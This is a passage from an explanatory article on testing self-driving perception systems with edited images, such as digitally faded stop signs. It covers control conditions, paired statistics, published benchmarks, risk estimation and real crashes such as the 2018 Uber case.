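The vision system misses 50 more signs in the faded versions than in the original photographs. But it also misses 15 more when the software redraws the sign in its original colour, so fading accounts for only 35 of the extra misses. Many published figures lack this correction, including the 18.8-point loss that Shetty and colleagues measured against untouched photographs.

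The subtraction is valid only if the traces of editing harm recognition equally on red and pale signs. A pale sign has less contrast, so the same slight blur might matter more. The software may also redraw a familiar red sign more cleanly than an unusual pink one. A tester can check for this with a sham edit, a change of similar size that shouldn't affect the answer, such as repainting the sign in another fresh red.

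### Testing paired counts

Because every photograph appears in both versions, the tester should compare the results photograph by photograph. Suppose the 25 and 60 misses overlap like this:

| | Found when faded | Missed when faded |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the control | 435 | 40 |
| Missed in the control | 5 | 20 |

Only the 45 photographs with different results help to compare the two versions. If fading made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The probability that 45 tosses split at least as unevenly as 40 to 5 is about 8 in 100 million, so chance is a very poor explanation.

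This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. With b photographs missed only when faded and c missed only in the control, a common approximation is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 35² / 45 = 27.2

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. The tester should also report the size of the effect, which here is 35 in 500, or 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.4 to 9.6 points.

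A small test can point in the same direction but provide little evidence. With 50 photographs, a system might miss four signs only when they are faded and one only in the control. Five coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the photographs are independent. If 30 of the 40 extra misses came from video frames of one sign, the tester would mostly have learned about that sign. Mütze and colleagues found that misses kept recurring in the same scenes, so a tester should count scenes as well as photographs.

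### Controls in published experiments

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) ran a no-edit control on four image classifiers. Their software captions a photograph, and a language model changes one thing in the caption, such as the background or an adjective, but not the object the classifier has to name. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match. One edit turned the huskies pulling a dog sled into schnauzers, and the classifier ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled. For the control, the diffusion model reconstructed each photograph with its caption unchanged.

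| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

Reconstruction lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while the edits lowered it by 4.2 to 8.0 points. Therefore, the diffusion process alone can't explain the losses.

Wrong labels could explain part of the measured losses. One edit, for example, turned a typewriter into a stapler, but the picture kept the label "space bar". Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited pictures, and on average they found the original label still plausible for 95%. If the other 5% were all wrongly labelled, they could lower a classifier's score by up to 5 points, which is about as much as some of the losses. Prabhu and colleagues consider such errors too rare to matter much, but their own figures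 make this less certain.

The comparison is also between the average over all edited pictures and the average over all originals, so it is not fully paired. A photograph with several usable edits counts more than a photograph with none.

In *EditCLEVR*, Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish (2026) measured how much a model's internal description of a scene changes when the scene itself doesn't. They rendered 20,000 pairs of pictures of simple objects, such as cubes and cylinders. In most pairs, one object differs in colour, material, size or shape. In 2,000 no-edit pairs, the objects and their positions are identical, and the pictures differ only in the renderer's seed, the number that sets its random variation.

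Vision models represent each object as a list of numbers, or vector. The benchmark scales every vector to length 1 and calculates the average distance between an object's vectors in the two pictures:

drift = (|z₁ − z₁′| + |z₂ − z₂′| + … + |zₙ − zₙ′|) / n

Here z₁ is the vector of the first object in one picture, z₁′ is its vector in the other, and n is the number of objects. Drift can range from 0 to 2. The table compares it with the share of real edits for which a simple classifier, reading the vectors, described the new scene correctly and found only the intended change:

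| Model | Drift with no edit | Edits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DINO, with true outlines | 0.240 | 81.7% |
| SigLIP 2, with true outlines | 0.270 | 86.2% |
| Slot Attention | 0.073 | 1.1% |
| DINO, with outlines from DINOSAUR | 0.070 | 11.2% |

The models with the least drift on no-edit pairs were the worst at reading edits. A model that ignored its input entirely would have no drift, so low drift on these pairs isn't evidence of good vision. The control is useful only alongside the results for real edits.

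Drift measures the model's internal numbers rather than its answers, so a drift of 0.24 doesn't mean the model makes mistakes on unchanged scenes. Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish also warn against treating results on their artificial scenes as evidence of real-world robustness.

### The plate in the grass

An edit can also introduce a second change that the tester doesn't notice. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised only 2% of the plates. A tester who missed the second change might conclude that grass confuses the classifier.

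But the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while nearly all of Stable Diffusion's plates were empty. The researchers therefore used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the diffusion model from example pictures. With a word learned from ImageNet's plates, the generated plates looked much more like those in ImageNet. The classifier's accuracy was 90% when no setting was specified, 75% when the plates were in grass, and 6% when the researchers asked for empty plates.

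So the classifier lost about 15 points because of the grass and 84 because of the missing food. A control could have revealed the mistake early, because Stable Diffusion also drew empty plates when the prompt was just "a photo of a plate".

To check their explanation, Vendrow and colleagues photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass. This is a good design because it separates the effect of an empty plate from the effect of the background. They say the results confirm that emptiness was the cause, but they showed too few photographs to estimate how large the effect is on real plates.

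The same mistake could easily happen with a stop sign. If most of the faded signs in an image generator's training data were on abandoned roads, the generator may add rust, weeds or a crooked post when it fades the paint. A tester should compare the mask with the pixels that changed, and look for unrequested changes inside the mask.

### From single failures to a failure mode

A list of 35 missed signs is not yet a failure mode. The tester also has to find the condition under which the misses recur, and a severity curve is a good place to start. Suppose the 60 misses in the invented example came from fading at a severity of 0.50, and the tester repeats the experiment at other grades:

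| Severity | Signs missed (of 500) | Extra misses compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 31 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 145 | 120 |
| 1.00 | 290 | 265 |

The steady rise in misses supports fading as the cause. If the control already had 55 misses and every grade had about 60, the software would be the more likely cause. The curve also gives the developer a specific problem to work on, since the detector handles slight fading but starts to fail badly somewhere between 0.50 and 0.75.

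Results on a single photograph can be less regular. If the detector misses a sign at 0.50 but finds it again at 0.75, its confidence is probably close to the threshold, so the miss at 0.50 is weak evidence of a limit.

Changing one property at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, but it can miss failures that occur only when two properties change together. Suppose fading alone raises the miss rate by 7 percentage points, partly covering the object with leaves raises it by 5, and doing both raises it by 30. If the effects simply added up, the increase would be 12 points, so the other 18 come from the combination. To measure this, the tester needs four versions of each photograph: unchanged, faded, covered, and both faded and covered.

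Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) found a real example with *3DB*, a tool that renders 3D models of everyday objects while varying the background, pose, size and other properties. The classifier they tested, ResNet-18, was generally very accurate on an orange at double zoom but failed at the same zoom in front of one well-lit mountain landscape. Testing each property separately would have missed this failure.

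*EditCLEVR* also found errors on new combinations of shape and colour. In one test, cubes appeared in colours that cylinders had during training, and vice versa. The share of edits read correctly from DINO's vectors fell from 81.7% to 13.5%, even with perfect outlines of the objects. With SigLIP 2, the edited property was right in 98% of cases, but the whole scene and the change were both correct in only 12.3%. A good result for one property can therefore hide errors in the rest of the scene.

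### Testing feature by feature

When a tester doesn't know which properties matter, software can search for them. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* presents Detect, a tool built on the image generator StyleGAN. StyleGAN has 9,088 adjustable numbers, called channels, and many of them each control one visible property, such as the height of a person's eyebrows.

Detect generates a picture, estimates which channels most affect the classifier's score, and changes those channels one at a time. It keeps the channels that shift the score by more than a set amount. A vision-language model then compares the pictures before and after each change to assess whether it affected what the classifier is supposed to recognise. If the score falls when only something irrelevant has changed, Detect reports a spurious feature.

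The researchers tested two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called SWAG, that decide whether a person is wearing glasses. For ResNet-50, 65% of the influential channels were relevant to the task, compared with 41% for SWAG. ResNet-50 also reacted to eyebrow height and clothing, and SWAG to lighting and the width of the face. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures did not reveal this difference in relevance, since ResNet-50 was right on 99.7% of them and SWAG on 99.2%.

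An influential feature doesn't necessarily cause a wrong answer. The tool's threshold for influence was a 40% change in the raw score, before that score is converted to a confidence. For a yes-or-no classifier, a raw score of 3 corresponds to a confidence of about 95%. If the score drops by 40%, to 1.8, the confidence is still about 86% and the answer stays the same.

The researchers also applied the method to YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with 50 generated pictures of cars. The detector's score changed with colour saturation, a bronze tint and contrast, among other properties. Fading is therefore worth testing on YOLOv8, but the experiment doesn't show how many cars the detector would miss.

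The channels don't separate properties perfectly. For SWAG, the study kept 60 channels but lists 39 as relevant and 56 as spurious, a total of 95. Some therefore seem to count as both, presumably because they altered the glasses in some faces but not in others. The starting pictures are also generated, so a tester who wants results for real objects has to repeat the important edits on photographs.

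### Descriptions of failures in words

Other software starts with the failures and searches for words to describe them. Prabhu and colleagues grouped their edits by the meaning of the changed words and looked for groups that strongly affected the classifier's confidence. They found, for example, that ResNet-50's confidence in "howler monkey" depended on the colour of the background. Their measure counts both rises and falls in confidence, so a group with a high score isn't necessarily a failure mode.

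Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, propose a stricter definition. A sentence describes a failure mode if

average score where the sentence applies < overall average score − β

where β is a margin that the tester chooses. They set it to a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. If a model averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 15, β is 3, and "taken at night" qualifies only if the model averages less than 67 on night pictures.

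Their methods sort pictures into easy and hard ones, group similar pictures, and choose sentences that describe each hard group. Most of the methods also compare the hard group with the most similar easy one, to exclude sentences that describe both. The researchers tested the methods on a segmentation model trained on clear daytime street scenes, using new pictures taken in the dark and in bad weather.

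The methods often chose "fog" and "rain". Both accurately described the pictures in the hard groups, but neither lowered the model's score enough to meet the definition. "Taken at night" did meet it, but the methods that compared hard groups with easy ones missed it because the easy groups also contained night scenes. A fluent description can therefore name a harmless condition and omit a harmful one. The methods also choose from a prepared list of sentences, so they can't describe a condition that isn't on the list.

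Even a sentence that meets the definition shows only that a condition and a low score occur together. Night pictures, for example, may also contain more glare, blur and wet roads, any of which could lower the score. To test whether the condition causes the low score, a tester can write the sentence down in advance, start with photographs that were not used to find it, and change only the property it names. If fading is the cause, the system should miss more objects in the faded versions than in the no-edit control or in versions with a sham edit of the same size.

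New photographs matter because a search tries many descriptions. If software proposes 100 descriptions and none is true, about five will pass a test at the 5% level by chance. Few of those would pass again on new photographs.

If the detector misses a real faded sign, a tester can also use the software to repaint the sign in fresh red. If the detector then finds it, but still misses a copy redrawn in the original pink, the faded colour probably caused the miss. This is especially good evidence because the detector failed on a real photograph before anyone edited it.

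### Heat maps as a source of hypotheses

A heat map colours each part of a picture according to how much it influenced the model's output. For a missed stop sign, it might highlight the sign's face. But the paint, the outline and the letters are all in that area, so the map can't show which of them influenced the output.

The researchers in the Detect study had this problem when they compared their tool with an older method that groups heat maps. The maps kept highlighting the area around the glasses, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier was responding to the glasses or to something irrelevant beside them. In the 2021 version of their paper, Leclerc and colleagues add that such explanations can be fragile and can mislead people about a model's general behaviour.

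Leclerc and colleagues used a different kind of heat map, which shows how accurate the classifier is when each part of an object is visible. Accuracy on a coffee mug fell when the inside was visible. They noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee and suspected that the classifier relied on the coffee. To test this, they rendered the mug with water, milk, coffee and mixtures of them.

From only 20.7% of the viewpoints, the classifier gave the same answer for every liquid. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and more water shifted its answers towards "bucket". The heat map had helped to identify what to test, but the evidence about cause came from the experiment with the liquids.

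Captions have the same limitation. The classifier did worst on mugs in scenes tagged "indoor", "city" or "building", and best in scenes tagged with skies, fields or mountains. A caption such as "mugs indoors" would have described the failures correctly, but accuracy also fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter may be the real problem. A tester could check by comparing accuracy on mugs in tidy and cluttered rooms.

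### Rebuilding failures in a real room

Even when a careful control shows that an edit caused a failure, the same change in the real world might not cause one. To test whether results on rendered pictures also hold for real photographs, Leclerc and colleagues built a detailed 3D model of a real studio and collected real objects for which they had 3D models. For each object, they chose ten rendered scenes, five that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then recreated the scenes in the studio and photographed them.

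Leclerc and colleagues matched the pictures using a phone app that laid a transparent copy of the rendered scene over the camera view, so they could move the object into exactly the right position. They had also adjusted the surfaces of the 3D models by hand, because scanning captures shine and reflections badly.

In 85% of cases, the classifier was right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both. It failed on half of the renderings, so this figure would have been 50% if the two sets of results were unrelated. This is strong evidence that many of the failures on renderings were real weaknesses.

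Agreement was lower for metal objects, such as a hammer and a drill, than for a bowl, a mug or a sandal. Road signs may be similarly difficult, because their reflective faces look different from different angles. The classifier was also weak even when the study appeared, with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The test changed the position and angle of objects rather than their colour or shape.

A simulation can agree with reality on most chosen scenes and still miss most real failures. Suppose a better classifier fails on 50 of 1,000 rendered scenes, and that 85% agreement holds for failures and successes alike. About 43 of the 50 failures would then be real. But the classifier would also fail on about 143 of the 950 real scenes whose renderings it classified correctly, so the simulation would have found only 23% of the real failures. The true share could be much higher if most of the 950 scenes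 are easy, but a test with equal numbers of simulated failures and successes can't show this.

Photographs used to check a rendering must match it, as another result from the study shows. On a plain white background, the classifier recognised the rendered bowl in only 17.5% of pictures, compared with 84% of the bowls in ImageNet. It recognised the rendered baseball in 100% of pictures, compared with 66% of the baseballs in ImageNet. The particular bowl and its bare surroundings probably explain much of the gap for bowls, since bowls were among the objects on which renderings and matching photographs agreed well.

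### Comparing edited pictures with real ones

Few of the experiments described so far include a real photograph of what each edited image shows. *LANCE*'s main results, for example, don't include photographs of real schnauzers pulling sleds. Some other studies compared generated and real pictures less directly, and their results differ.

The most encouraging result for fading and wear is that training on damage that Irshad and colleagues generated helped with real damaged signs. But training can benefit from pictures that are only roughly accurate, so this result doesn't show that a particular failure on a generated picture would also occur on the real sign.

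In tests by Mütze and colleagues, Grounding DINO with its better prompt missed generated objects about as often as real ones. YOLO-World looked worse on generated objects than on real ones, while Faster R-CNN looked much better. The generated objects were different things from the real ones, which may explain some of these gaps, but a tester can't assume that one correction will work for every detector.

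Artificial changes can also be too easy, as the pasted covers were in the tests by Kassaw and colleagues. A system that passes a test with edited images may therefore still fail in the real world.

For faded signs, a direct test would be fairly simple. A tester could photograph a fresh sign on a post, then swap it for a really faded one and photograph that too. The software would fade the fresh sign in the first picture to the colour measured on the old one. Each place would provide pictures of a fresh sign, a really faded sign and an edited one, all in the same position and nearly the same light.

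Suppose the tester does this at 200 places where the detector finds the fresh sign. The detector misses the really faded sign at 30 places and the edited one at 34, and 24 places are in both groups. Then 24 of the 34 failures on edited pictures (71%) also occur with the real sign, and the edited pictures reveal 24 of the 30 real failures (80%). The tester needs to count the shared places as well as the two totals, because 30 and 34 misses would overlap at about five places by chance. With only that overlap, the edited pictures would still give a reasonable estimate of how many faded signs the detector misses, but they would not help predict which ones.

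## What the tests can and cannot show about safety in use

Even if a detector misses signs edited to look faded, and photographs of really faded signs confirm the weakness, that doesn't settle whether a car with this detector is dangerous. The car may rarely meet such signs, recognise them when it gets closer, or stop because its map shows a junction. Passing every test doesn't settle the question either, because the car may still drive into something nobody thought of testing.

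### The two arguments in full

"It fails on variants, so it is unsafe" is a short version of a longer argument:

1. The perception system fails on some variants.
2. It also fails on real objects in the same condition.
3. The vehicle meets that condition in use.
4. When perception fails there, the vehicle sometimes causes harm.
5. This happens more often than is acceptable.

Tests on altered photographs show only that the system fails on those variants. Photographs of real objects in the same condition can show whether the failure carries over to them. A survey of the roads is needed to find out how often the condition occurs, and a study of the whole vehicle to find out how often the failure leads to harm. Regulators and the public have to decide how much harm is acceptable, since this cannot be measured.

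"It passes, so it is safe" also leaves most of its premises unstated:

1. The perception system gives the right answer on every tested variant.
2. It also gives the right answer on real objects in those conditions.
3. The tested conditions include everything important that the vehicle will meet, alone and in combination.
4. There were enough tests to rule out a failure rate that matters.
5. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings correctly also drives safely.

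The claim to have tested everything important is the hardest to defend, because nobody has a complete list of what a vehicle will encounter. Driving experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues show that a perfect test result can be misleading. With unaltered images, DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, completed all ten test roads in each of two simulators. For a later experiment, they trained another DAVE-2 model and tested it on 15 other roads, five of them very different from the training roads. Even in ordinary weather and with unaltered images, it succeeded on only 64%.

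No number of passed tests can prove that a detector recognises every faded sign that people can read. One confirmed failure disproves that claim, but it does not by itself show that the car is unsafe.

### The risk sum

The missing premises fit into one formula, which adds harm to the earlier sum for the rate of occurrence:

R = Σ p(v) · f(v) · h(v)

The probability of harm from perception failures per encounter is R = Σ p(v) f(v) h(v), where the sum covers every condition v, such as a stop sign faded to pale pink. Here p(v) is the share of encounters in which the condition occurs, f(v) is the probability that perception then fails, and h(v) is the probability that such a failure leads to harm.

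Suppose tests show that a detector misses 30% of badly faded stop signs, and that the same figure holds on the road. The other numbers in this table are invented:

| Stop signs this faded, p | Missed, f | Misses that lead to a crash, h | Crashes per billion stop signs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10 | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
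| 1 in 10 | 30% | 1 in 100 | 300,000 |

The test result is the same in every row, but the risk differs by a factor of 100,000. In the last row, a detector that missed only 3% of signs would cause 30,000 crashes, far more than the detector that misses 30% causes in any other row. The failure rate alone can't show which of two cars is safer, unless they drive in the same places and respond to errors in the same way.

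The probability of harm also depends on the type of error. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, give two examples of mistakes that sign classifiers often make. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 could make a car speed up dangerously. Mistaking a school crossing sign for a cycle crossing sign is usually less serious, because both signs warn the driver to take care. The paper ranks errors by multiplying the probability of each by its severity, whereas overall accuracy counts the two mistakes equally.

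Multiplying averages can also give the wrong risk. Suppose a car passes faded signs equally often on quiet and busy roads. On quiet roads it misses 50% of them, and 0.1% of the misses lead to a crash. On busy roads it misses 10%, and 5% of the misses lead to a crash. The average miss rate is 30% and the average probability of a crash after a miss is 2.55%, which multiply to 0.77%. The correct risk per sign is 0.05% on quiet roads and 0.5% on busy roads, which average to about 0.28%. Multiplying the averages overstates the risk almost threefold because most misses happen on quiet roads, where they are less likely to lead to a crash. If most misses happened on busy roads, it would understate the risk.

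A failed test is a good reason to measure p and h, although it doesn't determine R. If regulators would accept ten crashes per billion stop signs, only the first row of the table meets that limit. A developer who doesn't know which row describes the car has no grounds for calling it safe, even if nobody can yet show that it is unsafe.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure can prove

Reliability engineers estimate failure rates from samples of real use. If a system fails at an unknown rate q and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result satisfies

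(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 3,000 trials would have no failures. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high, because a car that passes ten stop signs a day could then miss three or four a year. To bring the upper limit on that rate down to one in a million, a tester would need three million trials without a failure. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so showing a lower rate by this method would take about 300 million miles without a death. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) gives the danger of road testing and the millions of miles it requires as reasons to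 test in simulators instead.

The rule assumes that each trial is a random draw from the conditions in which people use the system. But testers choose variants because they are interesting, or use a search to find ones likely to cause errors. If a detector detects all 3,000 faded signs in a test, we still don't know how often it misses signs behind leaves, which may be far more common.

Variants of the same photograph also aren't independent of each other. If a tester makes 3,000 variants by altering 200 photographs in 15 ways each, a common approximation for the number of independent trials is

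n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of variants per photograph and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 variants are worth 3,000 / 8, or 375 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. If all 15 versions always gave the same result, the limit would be 1.5%. Even these limits apply only to the population from which the tester drew the 200 photographs, with conditions mixed as they are in the test.

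If a developer retrains the detector until it passes the same 3,000 variants, the clean result is partly a product of the retraining, and the rule no longer applies. The final test needs images that nobody used to improve the system.

Testing with variants deliberately harder than ordinary driving does not show that the failure rate on the road will be lower, because images have no single scale of difficulty. Engineers can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. A detector, however, can pass severe fading and fail on light fading combined with shade. Kassaw and colleagues also found real occlusion harder for classifiers than the artificial covers meant to imitate it.

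### From one photograph to a moving vehicle

Leonhard and colleagues point out that tests on stored images leave out the feedback between perception and control. If a car steers slightly too far left because of one image, its next image shows the road from farther left. The error may then grow, or the car may correct it. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine what it sees next, so the tester can observe which happens.

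Lambertenghi and colleagues tried their 32 perturbations both ways, except that they left two geometric changes out of the stored-image test. For stored images, they used SegFormer, which assigns a class to every pixel, on computer-generated street scenes. For driving, they used DAVE-2 in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with 50 runs per perturbation in each (ten roads at five intensities). Here are some of the results:

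| Perturbation | SegFormer, average IoU | DAVE-2 in Udacity, runs completed | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Random bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Greyscale | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |
| Black rectangles | 0.64 | 84% | 66% |

The table doesn't show that snow hardly affects perception but ruins driving, or that random pixels do the opposite, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different models with different tasks, trained on different images. DAVE-2 may have interpreted the snowy pictures very badly. To find out how errors in perception affect driving, a tester would have to use the same perception model in both tests.

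The two simulator columns are easier to compare because they use the same network design, although the researchers trained it separately for each simulator. With snow, the network completed 30% of runs in one simulator and 96% in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the main reason is probably how the simulated cars move. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car calculates the car's new position directly from its commands. So the same alteration can be dangerous in one vehicle and almost harmless in another. None of these perturbations alters only a single object, so the results don't show what would happen if one sign faded.

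Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, studied the link between perception and driving more directly. They ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on real recordings and compared its output with the correct labels. From the differences, they built a statistical model of its errors:

perceived world = real world + error

The error model determines whether the system detects each object and how far off its estimated position is, depending on the object's direction, distance and visibility. Apollo's driving software then drove in a simulator with these errors in its input. The researchers made three versions of the model, for a camera, for lidar and for both together, and ran each one 500 times in each of three situations.

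In one situation, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. The camera version could not drive safely, although it detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two versions did. Its estimates of the pedestrian's position were so poor that the car didn't predict the collision. The three versions would have scored about the same on a test that counted only detections.

When the researchers added a slower vehicle in front of the car, the car drove more slowly, which made the results safer with every version. Perception errors therefore did less harm in the busier scene. A tester can't determine h from photographs of the pedestrian alone, because h also depends on the surrounding traffic and how the car responds to it.

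Piazzoni and colleagues add that a long gap in detection can matter more than several short ones, and that many objects in a picture are irrelevant to the car's next action. Their simulation doesn't include false detections of objects that aren't there, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from lookalikes unless those errors are added.

### Several chances to see the same sign

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times. Suppose its detector misses the sign in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be one in ten billion. But a sign that is faded in one frame is faded in the next, so misses tend to cluster. If a missed frame is followed by another miss 90% of the time, the chance of missing the sign in ten given consecutive frames is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%. The average miss rate is 10% in both cases, so a test on single photographs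 can't distinguish them.

Tracking software links detections of the same object from frame to frame, and it can fill short gaps. It can also make matters worse. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 study by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, compared several trackers on recordings chosen for their difficulty:

| System | Recall | Precision |
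|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| With OC-SORT | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| With BoostTrack++ | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| With Qualcomm's tracker | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The two standard trackers removed false detections but also lost real signs. The engineers attribute this to the trackers' assumptions about motion, which don't suit signs because a sign grows faster and faster in the picture as the car approaches. A faded sign that the detector finds in only a few scattered frames may be especially easy to lose this way. Qualcomm's tracker allows for this accelerating growth and found slightly more signs than the detector alone.

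The engineers also tested the whole system on 221,068 recordings, covering more than 2,500 hours of driving in over 60 countries. It missed 0.49% of signs overall: 0.32% in towns, 0.66% on rural roads and 1.16% on highways. In heavy snow it missed 0.27%, compared with 0.52% in clear weather. The engineers attribute this to cars driving more slowly in snow, which gives the system more time to see each sign. A test with snow added to photographs would not show this effect.

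These recordings are much closer to a sample of real use than a set of variants is. But they come from the company's own test fleet, and outsiders can't check them. They average about 41 seconds each, so many probably come from the same drives and aren't independent. The 0.49% miss rate also covers all signs, and the rate for badly faded ones could be far higher without noticeably changing the overall figure.

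### Commercial sign readers

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that some commercial systems for reading road signs store each sign they detect. The system keeps the sign's type and position in memory until the car has passed it, however long that takes.

Remembering detections makes a car less likely to miss a sign but more likely to store a false one. Suppose a car has n independent chances to detect a sign and misses it each time with probability m. It misses the sign on every chance with probability mⁿ. If a lookalike fools the car each time with probability a, the car stores a false sign with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. With 20 chances, a car that misses a sign on 90% of its chances still finds it in 88% of approaches, but a lookalike that fools the detector on only 10% of chances is also stored in 88% of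 approaches. Memory, like tracking, helps less when misses persist from frame to frame.

The researchers tested four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, with stickers that earlier studies had designed to hide signs from detectors. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies. Poor copies of the stickers can't easily explain the difference, since the reproduced attacks succeeded 60.5% to 98.7% of the time on the detectors they were designed for.

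Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the attacks' low success rate on real cars. When they recalculated the results of some earlier attacks to account for memory, success rates fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less. Memory may be only part of the explanation, because attacks also often fail on models other than the one they were designed for.

These results are strong evidence against inferring a car's failure rate from that of a single model, but they aren't evidence that commercial cars recognise worn signs. This is because an attack sticker exploits the weaknesses of a particular model, while fading removes contrast that every camera needs. Two of the attacks also worked every time, so the low average success rate of 6.67% can hide a completely reliable attack on an individual car.

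### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

According to an NTSB statement quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, the self-driving system in the fatal Uber crash detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system's label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The software treated her as moving along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car when the label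 was vehicle or bicycle, and as standing still when it was unknown object.

Each change of label also made the software treat her as a new object and discard her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, 4.4 seconds after first detecting her. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels almost 80 metres in 4.4 seconds.

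In this case, the system would have passed a test that measured only whether it detected an object. It would have failed a classification test, but the failure might not have seemed urgent, because a car that labels a person "bicycle" and still brakes does no harm. The error was so dangerous in this car because the rest of the software depended on a stable label.

Other decisions removed chances to prevent the crash. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the system's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, which the NTSB said removed a layer of safety. The person meant to supervise the car was looking away from the road. In the risk sum, the changing labels were part of f, and these other decisions raised h.

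Tests with altered objects might have exposed the unstable labels. A tester could have put a bicycle beside a pedestrian in a video and counted how often the label changed. But the tester would also have needed to examine the tracking and prediction software to discover that each change erased the pedestrian's path.

### Which field failures would these tests have reached?

The 2026 recalls by the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox, which concerned closed freeway lanes and heavy smoke, allow a similar comparison. In the United States, a recall is often a software update that doesn't require a workshop visit.

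Road crews close a lane with cones, barriers and signs. If a car enters the lane because it missed a dirty or flattened cone, tests with faded and deformed objects could reveal the weakness. But a car that recognises every cone, and so passes every test of single objects, can still fail to detect that together they close the lane. A better test for this failure would keep the cones intact, change their arrangement and check the car's planned route.

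Heavy smoke can occlude objects, and Gijzen and colleagues included it among their artificial covers. A tester could hide half of a parked car behind smoke and check whether the detector still finds it. Real smoke can also hide the road, reduce contrast across the whole scene and scatter lidar pulses. The right response may be to slow down or stay out of the smoke, and a detector's list of objects doesn't show whether the car would do so.

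Reduced visibility is also the subject of a US federal inquiry into Tesla. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the vehicle safety regulator, opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In each crash, a car was using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. One crash killed a pedestrian. The regulator set out to examine whether the software could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

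A faded object loses contrast, as an object in fog does, so a detector that fails on pale signs may also have trouble in fog. But fog affects the whole image and hides distant objects more than near ones, and glare can leave part of the image with no information. Altering a single object therefore can't replace tests in poor visibility. The regulator's question also concerns whether the system detects when its view is poor. Tests in which "unknown" is the right answer come closest to measuring this, if the tester also checks what the car does after the system gives that answer.

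None of these cases is mainly about a faded or bent sign, but there are too few of them to conclude that testing with such signs is misdirected. Although recalls and inquiries are good evidence that a kind of failure happens, a kind missing from them may still occur. If a developer finds that a detector misses faded signs and fixes it before release, there is nothing to recall. Missed signs may also cause crashes that investigators attribute to something else, or near misses that nobody reports.

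### The testers' case and the reliability engineers' case

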